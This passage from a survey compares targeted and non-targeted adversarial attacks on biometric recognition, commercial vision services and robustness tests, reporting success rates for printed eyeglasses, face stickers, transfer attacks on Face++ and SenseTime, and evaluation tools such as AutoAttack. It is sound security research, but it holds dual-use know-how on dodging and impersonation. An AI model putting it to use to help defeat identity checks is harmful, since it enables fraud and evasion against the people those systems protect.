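The third row shows how much the option to reject can matter. The closed-set GMM system always had to name someone and often named neither the speaker nor the target. The open-set version rejected 95% of the recordings and accepted the rest as the target. The two tests used different speakers and attack settings, so rejection may not explain the whole difference. A purpose-built non-targeted attack would probably achieve higher "any error" rates than those in the table.

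### What noise can do on its own

Random noise can cause many errors in speaker identification but rarely makes the system name a chosen person, according to *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*. The paper's targeted universal perturbations succeeded 97.2% of the time on one dataset. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* leaves out non-targeted attacks on identification because natural noise has a similar effect.

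This objection applies more to enrolled speakers than to strangers. When Chen, Chen and colleagues played loud white noise in a room, an open-set system rejected 97% of unaltered recordings of enrolled speakers but accepted only 10% of those of strangers. In a quiet room, the rates were 0% and 4%. Because noise alone can make a system reject enrolled speakers, a non-targeted success rate for them means little without the error rate for random noise of the same size.

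### Iris codes

Iris recognition systems usually convert an image of the iris into a string of bits, the iris code, and compare two codes by Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, attacked such a system using 3,040 images from 231 people. The filters usually used to make the code don't provide gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the filters and attacked the network instead.

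Two images match if the distance between their codes is below 0.32. The non-targeted attack moved an image's code away from the original until the distance passed 0.32. The targeted attack moved it towards another person's code until the distance fell to 0.25, a stricter threshold than a match requires.

The table gives results for steps of 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Perturbation size is the L2 norm divided by the number of usable pixels, in thousandths:

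| Bits the system compares | Non-targeted: iterations | Size | Targeted: iterations | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 27 | 0.44 | 50 | 1.17 |
| 1,024 bits known to the attacker | 27 | 0.20 | 77 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 bits unknown to the attacker | 46 | 1.02 | 80 | 1.92 |

The targeted goal took 1.7 to 2.8 times as many iterations as the non-targeted goal and a perturbation 1.9 to 4.7 times as large. Some of this difference comes from the targeted goal's stricter stopping rule. The targeted perturbation size is also divided by a smaller number, which counts only the pixels usable in both people's images. For the whole code, this smaller divisor alone could explain the difference in size only if the two images shared just 37% of their usable pixels.

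The targeted attack needed more effort even though it probably flipped fewer bits. The codes of two unrelated irises differ in about half of their bits, so the targeted attack had to flip about a quarter of the code to reach a distance of 0.25, while the non-targeted attack had to flip almost a third. But the targeted attack had to flip about half of the bits on which the two codes differed, including harder ones, whereas the non-targeted attack could flip whichever bits were easiest.

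With the same step size, the whole code and a limit of 50 iterations, the success rate was 57.3% for the non-targeted goal and 49.5% for the targeted one. These rates don't fit the non-targeted mean of 27 iterations, because together with the rates for other limits they imply a mean of at least 39. The order of the two goals is the same in both sets of figures, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

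### Palmprints

The most recent paired results are for palms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, trained a cross-shaped patch that covers about 4% of the image and works on many different palms. They had full access to each network and used the same patch size for both goals. Every targeted attack aimed at the same identity, number 0. Each cell gives the non-targeted success rate and then the targeted one:

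| Network | AISEC, 52 palms | IITD, 460 palms | Tongji, 600 palms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.8% / 0.6% | 97.5% / 1.8% | 99.6% / 10.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.9% / 0.0% | 88.7% / 17.3% | 96.0% / 46.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.6% / 0.8% | 96.5% / 25.1% | 99.0% / 61.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 95.6% / 8.8% | 98.7% / 16.5% | 95.5% / 74.8% |
| CompNet | 99.2% / 100% | 93.0% / 99.7% | 99.8% / 100% |
| CCNet | 88.4% / 83.8% | 79.5% / 86.4% | 99.8% / 100% |
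| CO3Net | 97.9% / 100% | 87.4% / 99.4% | 99.6% / 100% |

Non-targeted attacks were far easier than targeted ones on the first four networks, which are general image classifiers. The last three networks are designed for palmprints, and targeted attacks had the higher success rate on them in eight of nine cases, by 7 to 12 percentage points on IITD.

Counting rules can't explain the IITD result. Liu and colleagues exclude palms that already carry the target label from the targeted rate but not from the non-targeted rate, and this should affect only about one palm in 460. As with one of Wang and colleagues' transfer attacks, the targeted patches would also have worked better as non-targeted attacks. CSPA, an earlier cross-shaped patch attack, also had a higher success rate for the targeted goal (80.6%) than for the non-targeted one (25.9%) on CompNet and IITD.

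One possible cause is that the highest-scoring wrong identity can differ from palm to palm, so non-targeted training may push the single patch in conflicting directions. A fixed target avoids this conflict, which resembles the wavering between classes in Tariolle and Yger's random searches. However, this cause doesn't explain why the general networks behave so differently.

Using a single target, identity 0, is a serious limitation. The success of Willmott and colleagues' universal patterns varied widely between targets, so identity 0 may be unusually easy to reach on the palm networks or unusually hard to reach on the others.

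### Gait

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacked GaitSet, a network that compares sequences of silhouettes. The attack replaced a few silhouettes with generated ones that still looked like a walking person, so the perturbation budget was the share of frames replaced.

On a dataset of 20 people, GaitSet identified 67.8% of unaltered sequences correctly. They report remaining accuracy for the non-targeted goal and success for the targeted one. The third column converts accuracy into a success rate on sequences that GaitSet originally identified correctly, assuming that the attack corrected none of its errors:

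| Frames replaced | Accuracy under non-targeted attack | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 28.3% | 58% | 17.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 15.6% | 77% | 36.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.1% | 92% | 68.3% |

Non-targeted attacks succeeded more than three times as often as targeted ones with the smallest budget, but only about 1.4 times as often with the largest. On a larger dataset, He and colleagues also replaced frames with random generated silhouettes or real silhouettes of other people. Neither replacement lowered accuracy much, so the attack did more than disrupt the sequence.

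### Number of people and type of task

These experiments give little support for the expectation that enrolling more people widens the gap between targeted and non-targeted attacks, as adding classes seems to do for images. Among the three palm datasets, Tongji has the most palms and the highest targeted success on the general networks. On the gait dataset with 50 test subjects, targeted success on people walking normally was 15.1%, 37.6% and 65.6% for the three budgets, almost the same as with 20 people. The iris system compares codes one pair at a time, so the number of people enrolled doesn't affect the result.

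FakeBob's targeted attacks needed 1.6 to 3.7 times as many queries as its non-targeted attacks with five speakers, while Gupta and colleagues' successful targeted attacks needed 6 to 17 times as many with 1,000 image classes. This fits the expectation that the gap widens as the number of classes grows, but the attacks and models also differed greatly. None of these studies varied only the number of enrolled people.

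The design of the system had clearer effects. Switching from general to palm-specific networks reversed the ranking of targeted and non-targeted attacks on the same photographs, and allowing a speaker-recognition system to reject recordings changed the outcome for adversarial examples that missed their target.

### Biometrics without a paired comparison

Results for both targeted and non-targeted attacks on the same system seem to be missing for fingerprints, heart signals and brain signals. For fingerprints, *AdvBiom* (2023) measures dodging by how far an attack lowers the share of genuine pairs that a system accepts. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), the attacks on heart and brain signals impersonate a particular victim. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) uses six datasets of brain signals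 but also tests only impersonation.

A paired test on brain signals would need to report the error rates without an attack. In Tapal and Bagley's tests of people at rest, the equal error rate was about 31% to 50%. This is the rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine users. At that threshold, a third to a half of both impersonation and dodging attempts would succeed with unaltered recordings.

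## Tests on physical objects and commercial services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fed an altered file straight into a model they had downloaded or trained. Outside the laboratory, the attacker often doesn't know the model or its training data, and the service may accept only a few queries. A commercial service may also use its own labels, which may not include the class the attacker wants. Printing and wearing a perturbation changes it further, because the printer can't reproduce every colour and the camera records the result from different angles and distances and in different light.

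Such changes can prevent the intended error and still leave the system wrong. Suppose the system scores a person wearing printed glasses as 6 for the target, 5 for a third person and 2 for the wearer. If the camera lowers the target's score by 2, the system names the third person, so the wearer has failed to impersonate the target but has still dodged recognition. Dodging fails only if the wearer's score becomes the highest.

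Ordinary variation can cause dodging by itself. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues added coloured glasses with no adversarial pattern to photographs of faces. Depending on the network, 3% to 22% of these photographs dodged recognition, but about 1% or fewer matched a target chosen in advance.

### Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai

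Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of photographs. It returned up to ten labels per image, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They used 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly before the attack. They built every adversarial example with a chosen target, using an ensemble of four surrogate models, 300 steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255.

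They counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the returned list, and a non-targeted success if the true class appeared nowhere in it. Google's labels don't correspond exactly to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they treated labels with similar meanings as the same. They compared three losses, including Po+Trip, an earlier loss that strengthens the gradient as the attack proceeds:

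| Loss | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 7% |
| Po+Trip | 44% | 8% |
| Logit | 51% | 18% |

This counting rule is strict for non-targeted attacks and lenient for targeted ones. Counting only the first label would have given the same or higher non-targeted success rates and the same or lower targeted ones. A targeted success also isn't always a non-targeted success, because the list of labels can contain both the true class and the target.

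Both columns also come from the same targeted examples. Examples built only to remove the true class might have done better than 51%.

With 100 photographs, a result of 18% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 27%, so chance can't explain the gap between targeted and non-targeted success. The logit loss's lead over the other two losses is less certain. All three targeted rates are far below the 88% that the logit loss averaged in the laboratory on networks similar to its surrogates.

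The researchers who ran the 2016 transfer tests on five ImageNet networks also tried their examples on Clarifai, another image-labelling service. They submitted 200 targeted and 200 non-targeted examples and judged the returned labels by eye. Most of the non-targeted examples fooled the service, but they gave no exact rate. The targeted examples had these results:

| Surrogates | Label unrelated to the true class | Label close to the target |
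|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

The four-network examples reached the target on 38% of photographs when the hidden model was ResNet-152, about twice the rate on Clarifai. The difference in label sets may explain part of this drop, since Clarifai might have a label close to the target but not the target itself. Attacks using the logit loss also reached 18% on Google's service, but they changed the images much less, so the two services weren't necessarily equally robust.

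### Printed eyeglasses

Sharif and colleagues first tested printed eyeglass frames in 2016, on two face-recognition networks, one covering 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the frames, and the attacks used full knowledge of the networks. On average, the networks failed to recognise the wearer in 96% of photographs from dodging attempts and classified the wearer as the target in 68% of those from impersonation attempts.

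The impersonation average combines very different results. Four of the six impersonations worked in about 88% of photographs or more, and the other two in only about 16%. One wearer needed larger frames to dodge the smaller network, because the ordinary frames never worked.

The 2018 experiments made the attack harder. Three of the researchers again wore the frames, but they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle while a camera filmed them. The four networks had also been trained on faces with ordinary glasses, so that glasses alone would not cause errors. Under these conditions, the 2016 method had an average success rate of 67% for dodging and 31% for impersonation.

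A new method, which used a generator to design the frames, averaged 97% and 68%. The table compares its digital and physical results. Each physical figure is the average share of video frames over the three wearers:

| Network and number of people | Digital: dodging | Digital: impersonation | Physical: dodging | Physical: impersonation | Physical: impersonation with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
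| VGG, 10 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 57% |
| VGG, 143 | 100% | 88% | 99% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenFace, 10 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 58% |
| OpenFace, 143 | 100% | 90% | 99% | 71% | 21% |

The digital tests required a confidence above 92% for impersonation, so the last column is more comparable to them. A security system would probably require high confidence too. With high confidence required, successful impersonation fell from about 95% in the digital tests to 37% in the physical ones. It was also less common on the networks that recognised more people, although the wearers had different targets on each network.

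The physical impersonation rates are also generous because Sharif and colleagues sometimes chose another random target and tried again when an impersonation failed. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results that average 68%. If the ten abandoned targets had all scored zero, the average would have been 37%. An attacker who can switch targets after a failure has an easier task than one who must impersonate a particular person.

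Dodging had a higher success rate than impersonation in nine of the 12 combinations of wearer and network. The rates were equal in one, and impersonation's rate was higher by 2 and 4 percentage points in the other two. The frames from each video show the same person wearing the same glasses, so hundreds of frames provide far less evidence than hundreds of separate attempts would.

All these glasses were made for a known network. When Sharif and colleagues tested the successful dodging frames on a network with a different architecture, 20% to 52% still dodged recognition. They did not test whether impersonation transferred.

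### Stickers on the face

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, tested three small paper stickers placed around the eyebrows, nose and mouth. Their attack, FaceAdv, also had full access to the networks, each of which could recognise 153 people. Ten student volunteers aged 20 to 25 wore the stickers, facing a camera 50 cm away. Each tried to dodge recognition and to impersonate three randomly chosen people:

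| Network | Dodging: digital | Dodging: physical | Impersonation: digital | Impersonation: physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.0% | 75.0% | 63.2% | 4.2% |
| CosFace | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 29.2% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 54.2% |

On average, the success rate for dodging fell only from 95% in digital tests to 92% in physical tests, but the rate for impersonation fell from 82% to 29%. Shen and colleagues describe the impersonation decrease as about 50%, which is in percentage points. The rate fell by almost two-thirds relative to the digital tests.

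The physical results probably come from fewer attempts than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes ten volunteers and a count of video frames, but nearly all the dodging rates are multiples of 1/8 and nearly all the impersonation rates are multiples of 1/24. Those rates would fit eight volunteers with three targets each, if every attempt was counted as a complete success or failure. If so, ArcFace's 4.2% is one success in 24 attempts. CosFace's 29.2% is seven in 24, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%.

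Shen and colleagues also tested the generator-designed eyeglasses on the same three networks. The glasses dodged recognition in 50% to 62.5% of physical tests but never produced a successful impersonation. On VGGFace, the older network on which two of the eyeglass study's four networks were based, impersonation succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 40% and 96% in the original tests. Difficult targets were replaced in the original tests, which may explain part of this difference. Physical success rates evidently depend a good deal on who runs the test and how.

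### Printing, pose and lighting

Printing seems to have harmed impersonation in particular. Sharif and colleagues attribute most of the abandoned targets to glasses with many nearly black or white pixels, which the printer could not reproduce accurately. Their statistical analysis of all the physical tests found that the odds of misclassification with the least printable colours were about a third of those with the most printable.

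In the same analysis, pose could help or hinder an attack, depending on the network. On the VGG networks, turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of an error. On the OpenFace networks, tilting the head up or down by 10 degrees tripled the odds. The analysis counted any misidentification as an error, so it doesn't give separate effects for dodging and impersonation.

The sticker tests do separate them. Shen and colleagues varied one condition at a time, and the table gives the lowest and highest success rates:

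| Network | Goal | Distance, 30 to 70 cm | Light, 30 to 250 lux | Five head positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Dodging | 38–88% | 50–75% | 75–88% |
| ArcFace | Impersonation | 4–8% | 0–4% | 0–29% |
| CosFace | Dodging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | Impersonation | 29% | 29–33% | 17–42% |
| FaceNet | Dodging | 100% | 100% | 88–100% |
| FaceNet | Impersonation | 33–54% | 29–54% | 17–54% |

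Head position hardly affected dodging on CosFace and FaceNet, but impersonation success varied widely with it. The stickers for ArcFace were mostly on one side of the face. Impersonation succeeded in 29% of tests when the head turned to show that side, in 4% when it faced forward and in none when it turned the other way.

ArcFace was also the only network on which dodging success was unstable, falling from 88% at 30 cm to 38% at 70 cm. Conditions can therefore greatly affect dodging when the attack is only just strong enough. On the other two networks, the stickers may have been so much stronger than necessary that moderate changes in conditions made no difference.

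Average success rates can also hide the effect of lighting. When Sharif and colleagues varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, dodging averaged 96% and impersonation 61%, close to the 97% and 68% in the tests with moving heads. But between the two sets of tests, the rate changed by more than 20 percentage points for five of the 12 impersonations and only one of the 12 dodging attempts. One impersonation fell from 98% to 38%, and another rose from 65% to 100%. The wearers kept their heads still in the lighting tests, so light may not be the only cause of these changes.

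When the glasses were not designed for different lighting, one wearer's average dodging rate across the four networks fell from 88% to 40%, although with so few tests the fall could be due to chance.

### Commercial face recognition

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues trained the commercial service Face++ to recognise ten people, then digitally added glasses to the photographs. Randomly coloured glasses dodged recognition in several photographs. Impersonation required a search guided by the service's output, but all four attempts succeeded in each of three runs, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134.

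The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, which was enough for the attack. It also returned the three most likely people with their confidence scores. With only ten people enrolled, the target was often likely to be among those three, and the attacker could then use the target's score to guide the search. With more people enrolled, the results would be less useful for the search.

Other systems may allow no failed attempts. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) gives the example of a cash machine that alerts the cardholder after one failed impersonation. The researchers built digital adversarial examples on four surrogate models and tested them on three online services and a commercial system from SenseTime, without first querying any of these targets.

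The online tests used ten people for dodging and ten pairs of people for impersonation, with ten photographs or photograph pairs for each. The SenseTime test also had 100 attempts per goal:

| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| ColorReco | 98% | 74% |
| FaceVisa | 96% | 85% |
| Face++ | 95% | 69% |
| SenseTime | 89% | 62% |

All four systems performed verification. For the online services, the researchers used the vendors' thresholds, which were higher for impersonation than for dodging. On Face++, a dodging attack succeeded if the score was below 0.623 and an impersonation attack succeeded if it was above 0.691, so scores in between counted as failures for both. A single threshold between the two could have raised the success rates but not lowered them.

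Dodging was easier than impersonation on all four systems, as in most of the laboratory transfer tests on faces. This was true even though the researchers used the stricter test of dodging, which compares the altered photograph with its original.

A commercial model has often trained on far more photographs than the attacker can collect. SenseTime's had trained on 20 million, compared with 3 million for each surrogate. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in the laboratory, using surrogates trained on different amounts of data against a hidden ResNet-101 trained on 1.9 million photographs:

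| Photographs used to train each surrogate | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 98.8% | 25.2% |
| 600,000 | 81.3% | 17.5% |
| 60,000 | 34.5% | 7.1% |

Training the surrogate on the smallest dataset instead of the largest reduced success rates by a similar proportion for both goals, about 65% for dodging and 72% for impersonation in relative terms.

To compensate, Tang and colleagues trained the surrogates further on blended photographs of the people involved. On SenseTime's system, this raised the success rate of dodging from 70% to 89% and that of impersonation from 11% to 62%, narrowing the gap from 59 percentage points to 27. The method relied on at least 100 photographs of each person, which are probably easier for an attacker to find for a celebrity than for a private person.

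### Volunteers and later systems

Participants in the physical tests were either the researchers or young student volunteers. They cooperated with the attack, held a neutral expression or a set pose, and stayed at a controlled distance from the camera. The results are weak evidence about a crowded street or an airport, where both dodging and impersonation could be harder. The small groups also make the average for impersonation especially unreliable, because success varies so much between pairs of wearer and target. Dodging still did better than impersonation in separate tests with glasses, stickers and digital photographs, so the difference is unlikely to come from one unusual group of people.

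In 2023 physical tests of adversarial eyeglasses on six face models for near-infrared cameras, dodging again succeeded more often than impersonation, in 98% of attempts compared with 78%. A defence reduced impersonation to 37% but left dodging at 97%, so a defence that stops most impersonation attempts may barely reduce dodging.

There seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 that report both targeted and non-targeted attacks on the same commercial vision or face recognition service. Google, Clarifai, Face++ and SenseTime have probably replaced their models since the earlier experiments, so the success rates measured on their 2016 to 2021 systems can't be used to estimate how vulnerable the current ones are.

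## How the choice of goal changes a robustness test

Researchers also use attacks to measure how well a defence works, and the result can depend on whether the attack is targeted. They seem to disagree about which goal makes the stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner call non-targeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treats these statements as conflicting, tests both goals and sides with Kurakin and colleagues.

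### Two meanings of "stronger"

Carlini and Wagner describe what an attacker can do. An attacker who can make a model output any chosen label can also make it output a wrong one, but the reverse isn't true.

Kurakin and colleagues report scores from a 2017 competition, organised by Google Brain, in which teams submitted programs that altered 5,000 photographs without access to the defences they would face. Targeted and non-targeted attacks had the same L∞ budgets, from 4/255 to 16/255. The best non-targeted program caused an error in 78% of cases, averaged over all images and defences, while the best targeted program produced the chosen label in 40%. The team that won both attack contests found that its targeted examples did not transfer to other networks, so it designed them to fool several widely used ones. Its 40% success rate probably came mostly from defences built on those networks.

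Lindqvist also cites the competition as evidence that even "worst-case" targeted attacks are weak. For Carlini and Wagner, the worst case is the hardest target class. In the competition, the worst case is the defence an attack does worst against, and every targeted program scored zero on that measure.

Lindqvist's own test gave these accuracies on undefended networks, with a random target for each image:

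| Attack | CIFAR-10: non-targeted | CIFAR-10: targeted | MNIST: non-targeted | MNIST: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 8.5% | 84.0% | 0.8% | 98.3% |
| PGD | 10.9% | 44.9% | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| One gradient step | 17.6% | 46.4% | 90.7% | 96.4% |

The second row is hard to believe. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached every target on both datasets in their own experiments, and every image misclassified as its target lowers accuracy. A working targeted attack should have left accuracy close to zero, so the software or its settings were probably faulty. The MNIST results for PGD are also suspicious, because 40 steps lowered accuracy no more than one step did. Given both problems, the experiment is weak evidence about targeted or non-targeted attacks.

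In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) consider an attack stronger if it can produce a chosen label than if it can only cause errors. They consider a defence weaker if it resists only targeted attacks than if it resists non-targeted ones. A high targeted success rate is therefore good evidence that an attack is strong, and high accuracy under non-targeted attack is good evidence that a defence is strong.

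Testing with randomly chosen target classes can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose an attacker can make the model assign each photograph to only one of the 999 wrong classes within the allowed perturbation. An ideal non-targeted attack succeeds every time, but an ideal attack on a random target succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The difference is smaller in practice, because more classes are usually within reach and a targeted attack that misses its target may still make the model choose another wrong class.

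### Dog breeds and the case for targeted tests

Many researchers prefer targeted tests on ImageNet because some of its classes are very similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found it uninteresting when an attack made a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so they introduced an attack that targets the least likely class to produce more striking errors, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane.

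Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used random targets on ImageNet because a non-targeted attack there can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. They used non-targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also say that robustness to non-targeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

Similar classes make non-targeted results hard to interpret, because these attacks tend to end in a class the network already ranked highly. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many transfer studies report non-targeted success without checking which classes the examples end up in.

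A researcher can also solve this problem without a targeted test, either by reporting the wrong labels or by counting an error only when the new label belongs to a different group of classes. Either method would treat a shepherd labelled "Doberman" as a minor error, and neither would credit a defence just because the attack missed one particular class out of 999.

### The dispute over logit pairing

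In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) followed the advice about targeted tests when they evaluated a defence. Their method trains a network on photographs and adversarial versions of them, and adds a penalty when the logits for the two versions differ. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence they tested and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training without the penalty.

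Every attack in this ImageNet test targeted either a random class or the least likely one, and none ran for more than 10 steps. The test result is the lowest accuracy across all the attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 greatly lowered the network's accuracy, and they ran their main attacks for up to 1,000 steps. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen label, the network classified 0.6% of photographs correctly and gave 98.6% the target label. A non-targeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

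The number of steps therefore mattered much more than the goal at this budget. The random-target attack had already removed nearly all the accuracy, so switching to a non-targeted attack could lower it by only half a percentage point more. Engstrom and colleagues found that the defended network's loss around the photographs was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, which slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

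Whether an attack was targeted probably mattered more at smaller budgets. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* used an L∞ budget of 0.0015 for non-targeted attacks on a logit-pairing network and 0.04 for targeted ones, about 27 times as much. For its other five networks, the targeted budget was only 1.1 to 3.3 times the non-targeted one. If the budgets reflect how large a perturbation each attack needed, attacks with random targets would have made the logit-pairing network look unusually robust.

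Kannan and colleagues also trained on targeted examples. Engstrom and colleagues object that ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the true class, whereas a perturbation aimed at one wrong class may raise that loss far less. In their view, the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet doesn't apply to training a defence or showing that it is secure.

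No one directly refuted the original 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said their figures came from different models, which they had not released. The dispute does show that the released network had almost no robustness at the stated budget, and that a test with at most 10 steps could not reliably reveal this.

### Why trying several targets can work better

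A non-targeted attack can fail because it moves towards the wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain this with an input that has only one value. Suppose the attacker may change that value by any δ between −1 and 1, and the logits of two wrong classes, measured relative to the true class, are:

- Class A: −1 + 0.8δ
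- Class B: −1 − 1.2δ

Class A's score is still 0.2 below the true class's score when δ = 1, so A never overtakes the true class. Class B's score is 0.2 above the true class's score when δ = −1, so an attack targeting B can succeed.

An ordinary non-targeted attack raises whichever wrong class is currently higher. If its random starting δ is positive, it follows A to δ = 1 and stops there without causing an error. If the starting δ is negative, it follows B and succeeds. Each run therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two runs from independent random starts have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If one run targets A and another targets B, at least one always succeeds.

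Gowal and colleagues propose an attack called MultiTargeted. Each run targets one wrong class by raising its logit relative to that of the true class. The goal is still non-targeted because any wrong label counts as a success.

They prove that on a linear classifier, one run for each wrong class always finds the best perturbation if the set of allowed perturbations is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Each run increases the gap between two logits, which is a linear function, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a false peak. The highest of several linear functions can have false peaks, as it does at δ = 1 in the example.

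In a million random three-class linear classifiers, an ordinary attack with two random starts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that could be attacked, but on only 92.4% of those with just one wrong class within reach. It therefore misses more often on networks with fewer reachable classes, which tend to be better defended.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Gowal and colleagues also compared the two methods on defended networks, using the same number of gradient steps for each. The table gives robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

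| Network | L∞ budget | Steps per image, each method | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a related defence) | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Trying every target, as MultiTargeted does, helped a little on CIFAR-10 but made the attack slightly weaker on MNIST. Ordinary PGD had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tuned its settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's fixed. They attribute the MNIST result to the network being far from linear around each image, which makes using many random starts more important than the choice of loss. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

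Gowal and colleagues also found a case in which random targets gave a misleading ranking. Xie and colleagues had added denoising blocks to an ImageNet network, and it resisted both random-target attacks and ordinary non-targeted PGD better than a similar network without the blocks. Under MultiTargeted, the two networks were about equally robust at a budget of 16/255. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the blocks reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach. This would make a random target harder to hit and ordinary PGD more likely to pursue a class it can't reach, without protecting many more photographs.

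### AutoAttack and its nine targets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the same idea in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing defences:

| Attack | Use of targets | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | None | One run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with a loss based on logit ratios | Nine classes in turn | Nine runs of 100 iterations |
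| FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation | Nine classes in turn | Nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | None | One run of 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the run. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail to change its label to any wrong one. It therefore reports non-targeted robust accuracy, even though 18 of its 20 runs aim at a particular class. This figure doesn't measure how often an attacker could produce a label of their choice.

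AutoAttack's nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet. On ImageNet, AutoAttack could therefore miss a class that starts with a low score but is easy to reach.

Croce and Hein used targets in FAB mainly to reduce computation. As with DeepFool, the non-targeted version needs the gradient of every class at each iteration, while the targeted version needs at most two. On ImageNet, one iteration of all nine targeted runs therefore takes at most 18 gradients instead of 1,000. With ten classes, the targeted version saves no computation, because one non-targeted iteration needs only ten gradients.

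For Auto-PGD, they chose targets because the attack became stronger. Its non-targeted loss is:

−(true logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the bird photograph with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack just by producing very large logits. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target class's logit and slightly changes the denominator.

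Croce and Hein compared nine targets with non-targeted runs from five random starts. Here are some of the robust accuracies:

| Network and L∞ budget | Auto-PGD: non-targeted | Auto-PGD: nine targets | FAB: non-targeted | FAB: nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 46.03% | 44.28% | 45.41% | 44.75% |
| CIFAR-10, network with the largest gap, 8/255 | 48.41% | 35.93% | 38.88% | 35.41% |
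| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 31.66% | 28.48% | Not run | 28.74% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% | Not run | 28.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 89.75% | 90.57% | 91.75% | 93.69% |

On datasets other than MNIST, the nine-target version was stronger than the non-targeted one on 35 of 36 networks for Auto-PGD and on 29 of 32 for FAB. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the median improvement was about 2.75 percentage points for Auto-PGD but only 0.4 for FAB. On MNIST the non-targeted version was usually stronger, as in Gowal and colleagues' results.

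The targeted version had more computing time. At 100 iterations per run, its nine targets take 900 iterations, while the non-targeted version's five starts take 500. The extra iterations probably explain little of the difference in results. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with nine targets lowered accuracy further in 900 iterations than Gowal and colleagues' ordinary PGD did in 180,000 on what appears to be the same network.

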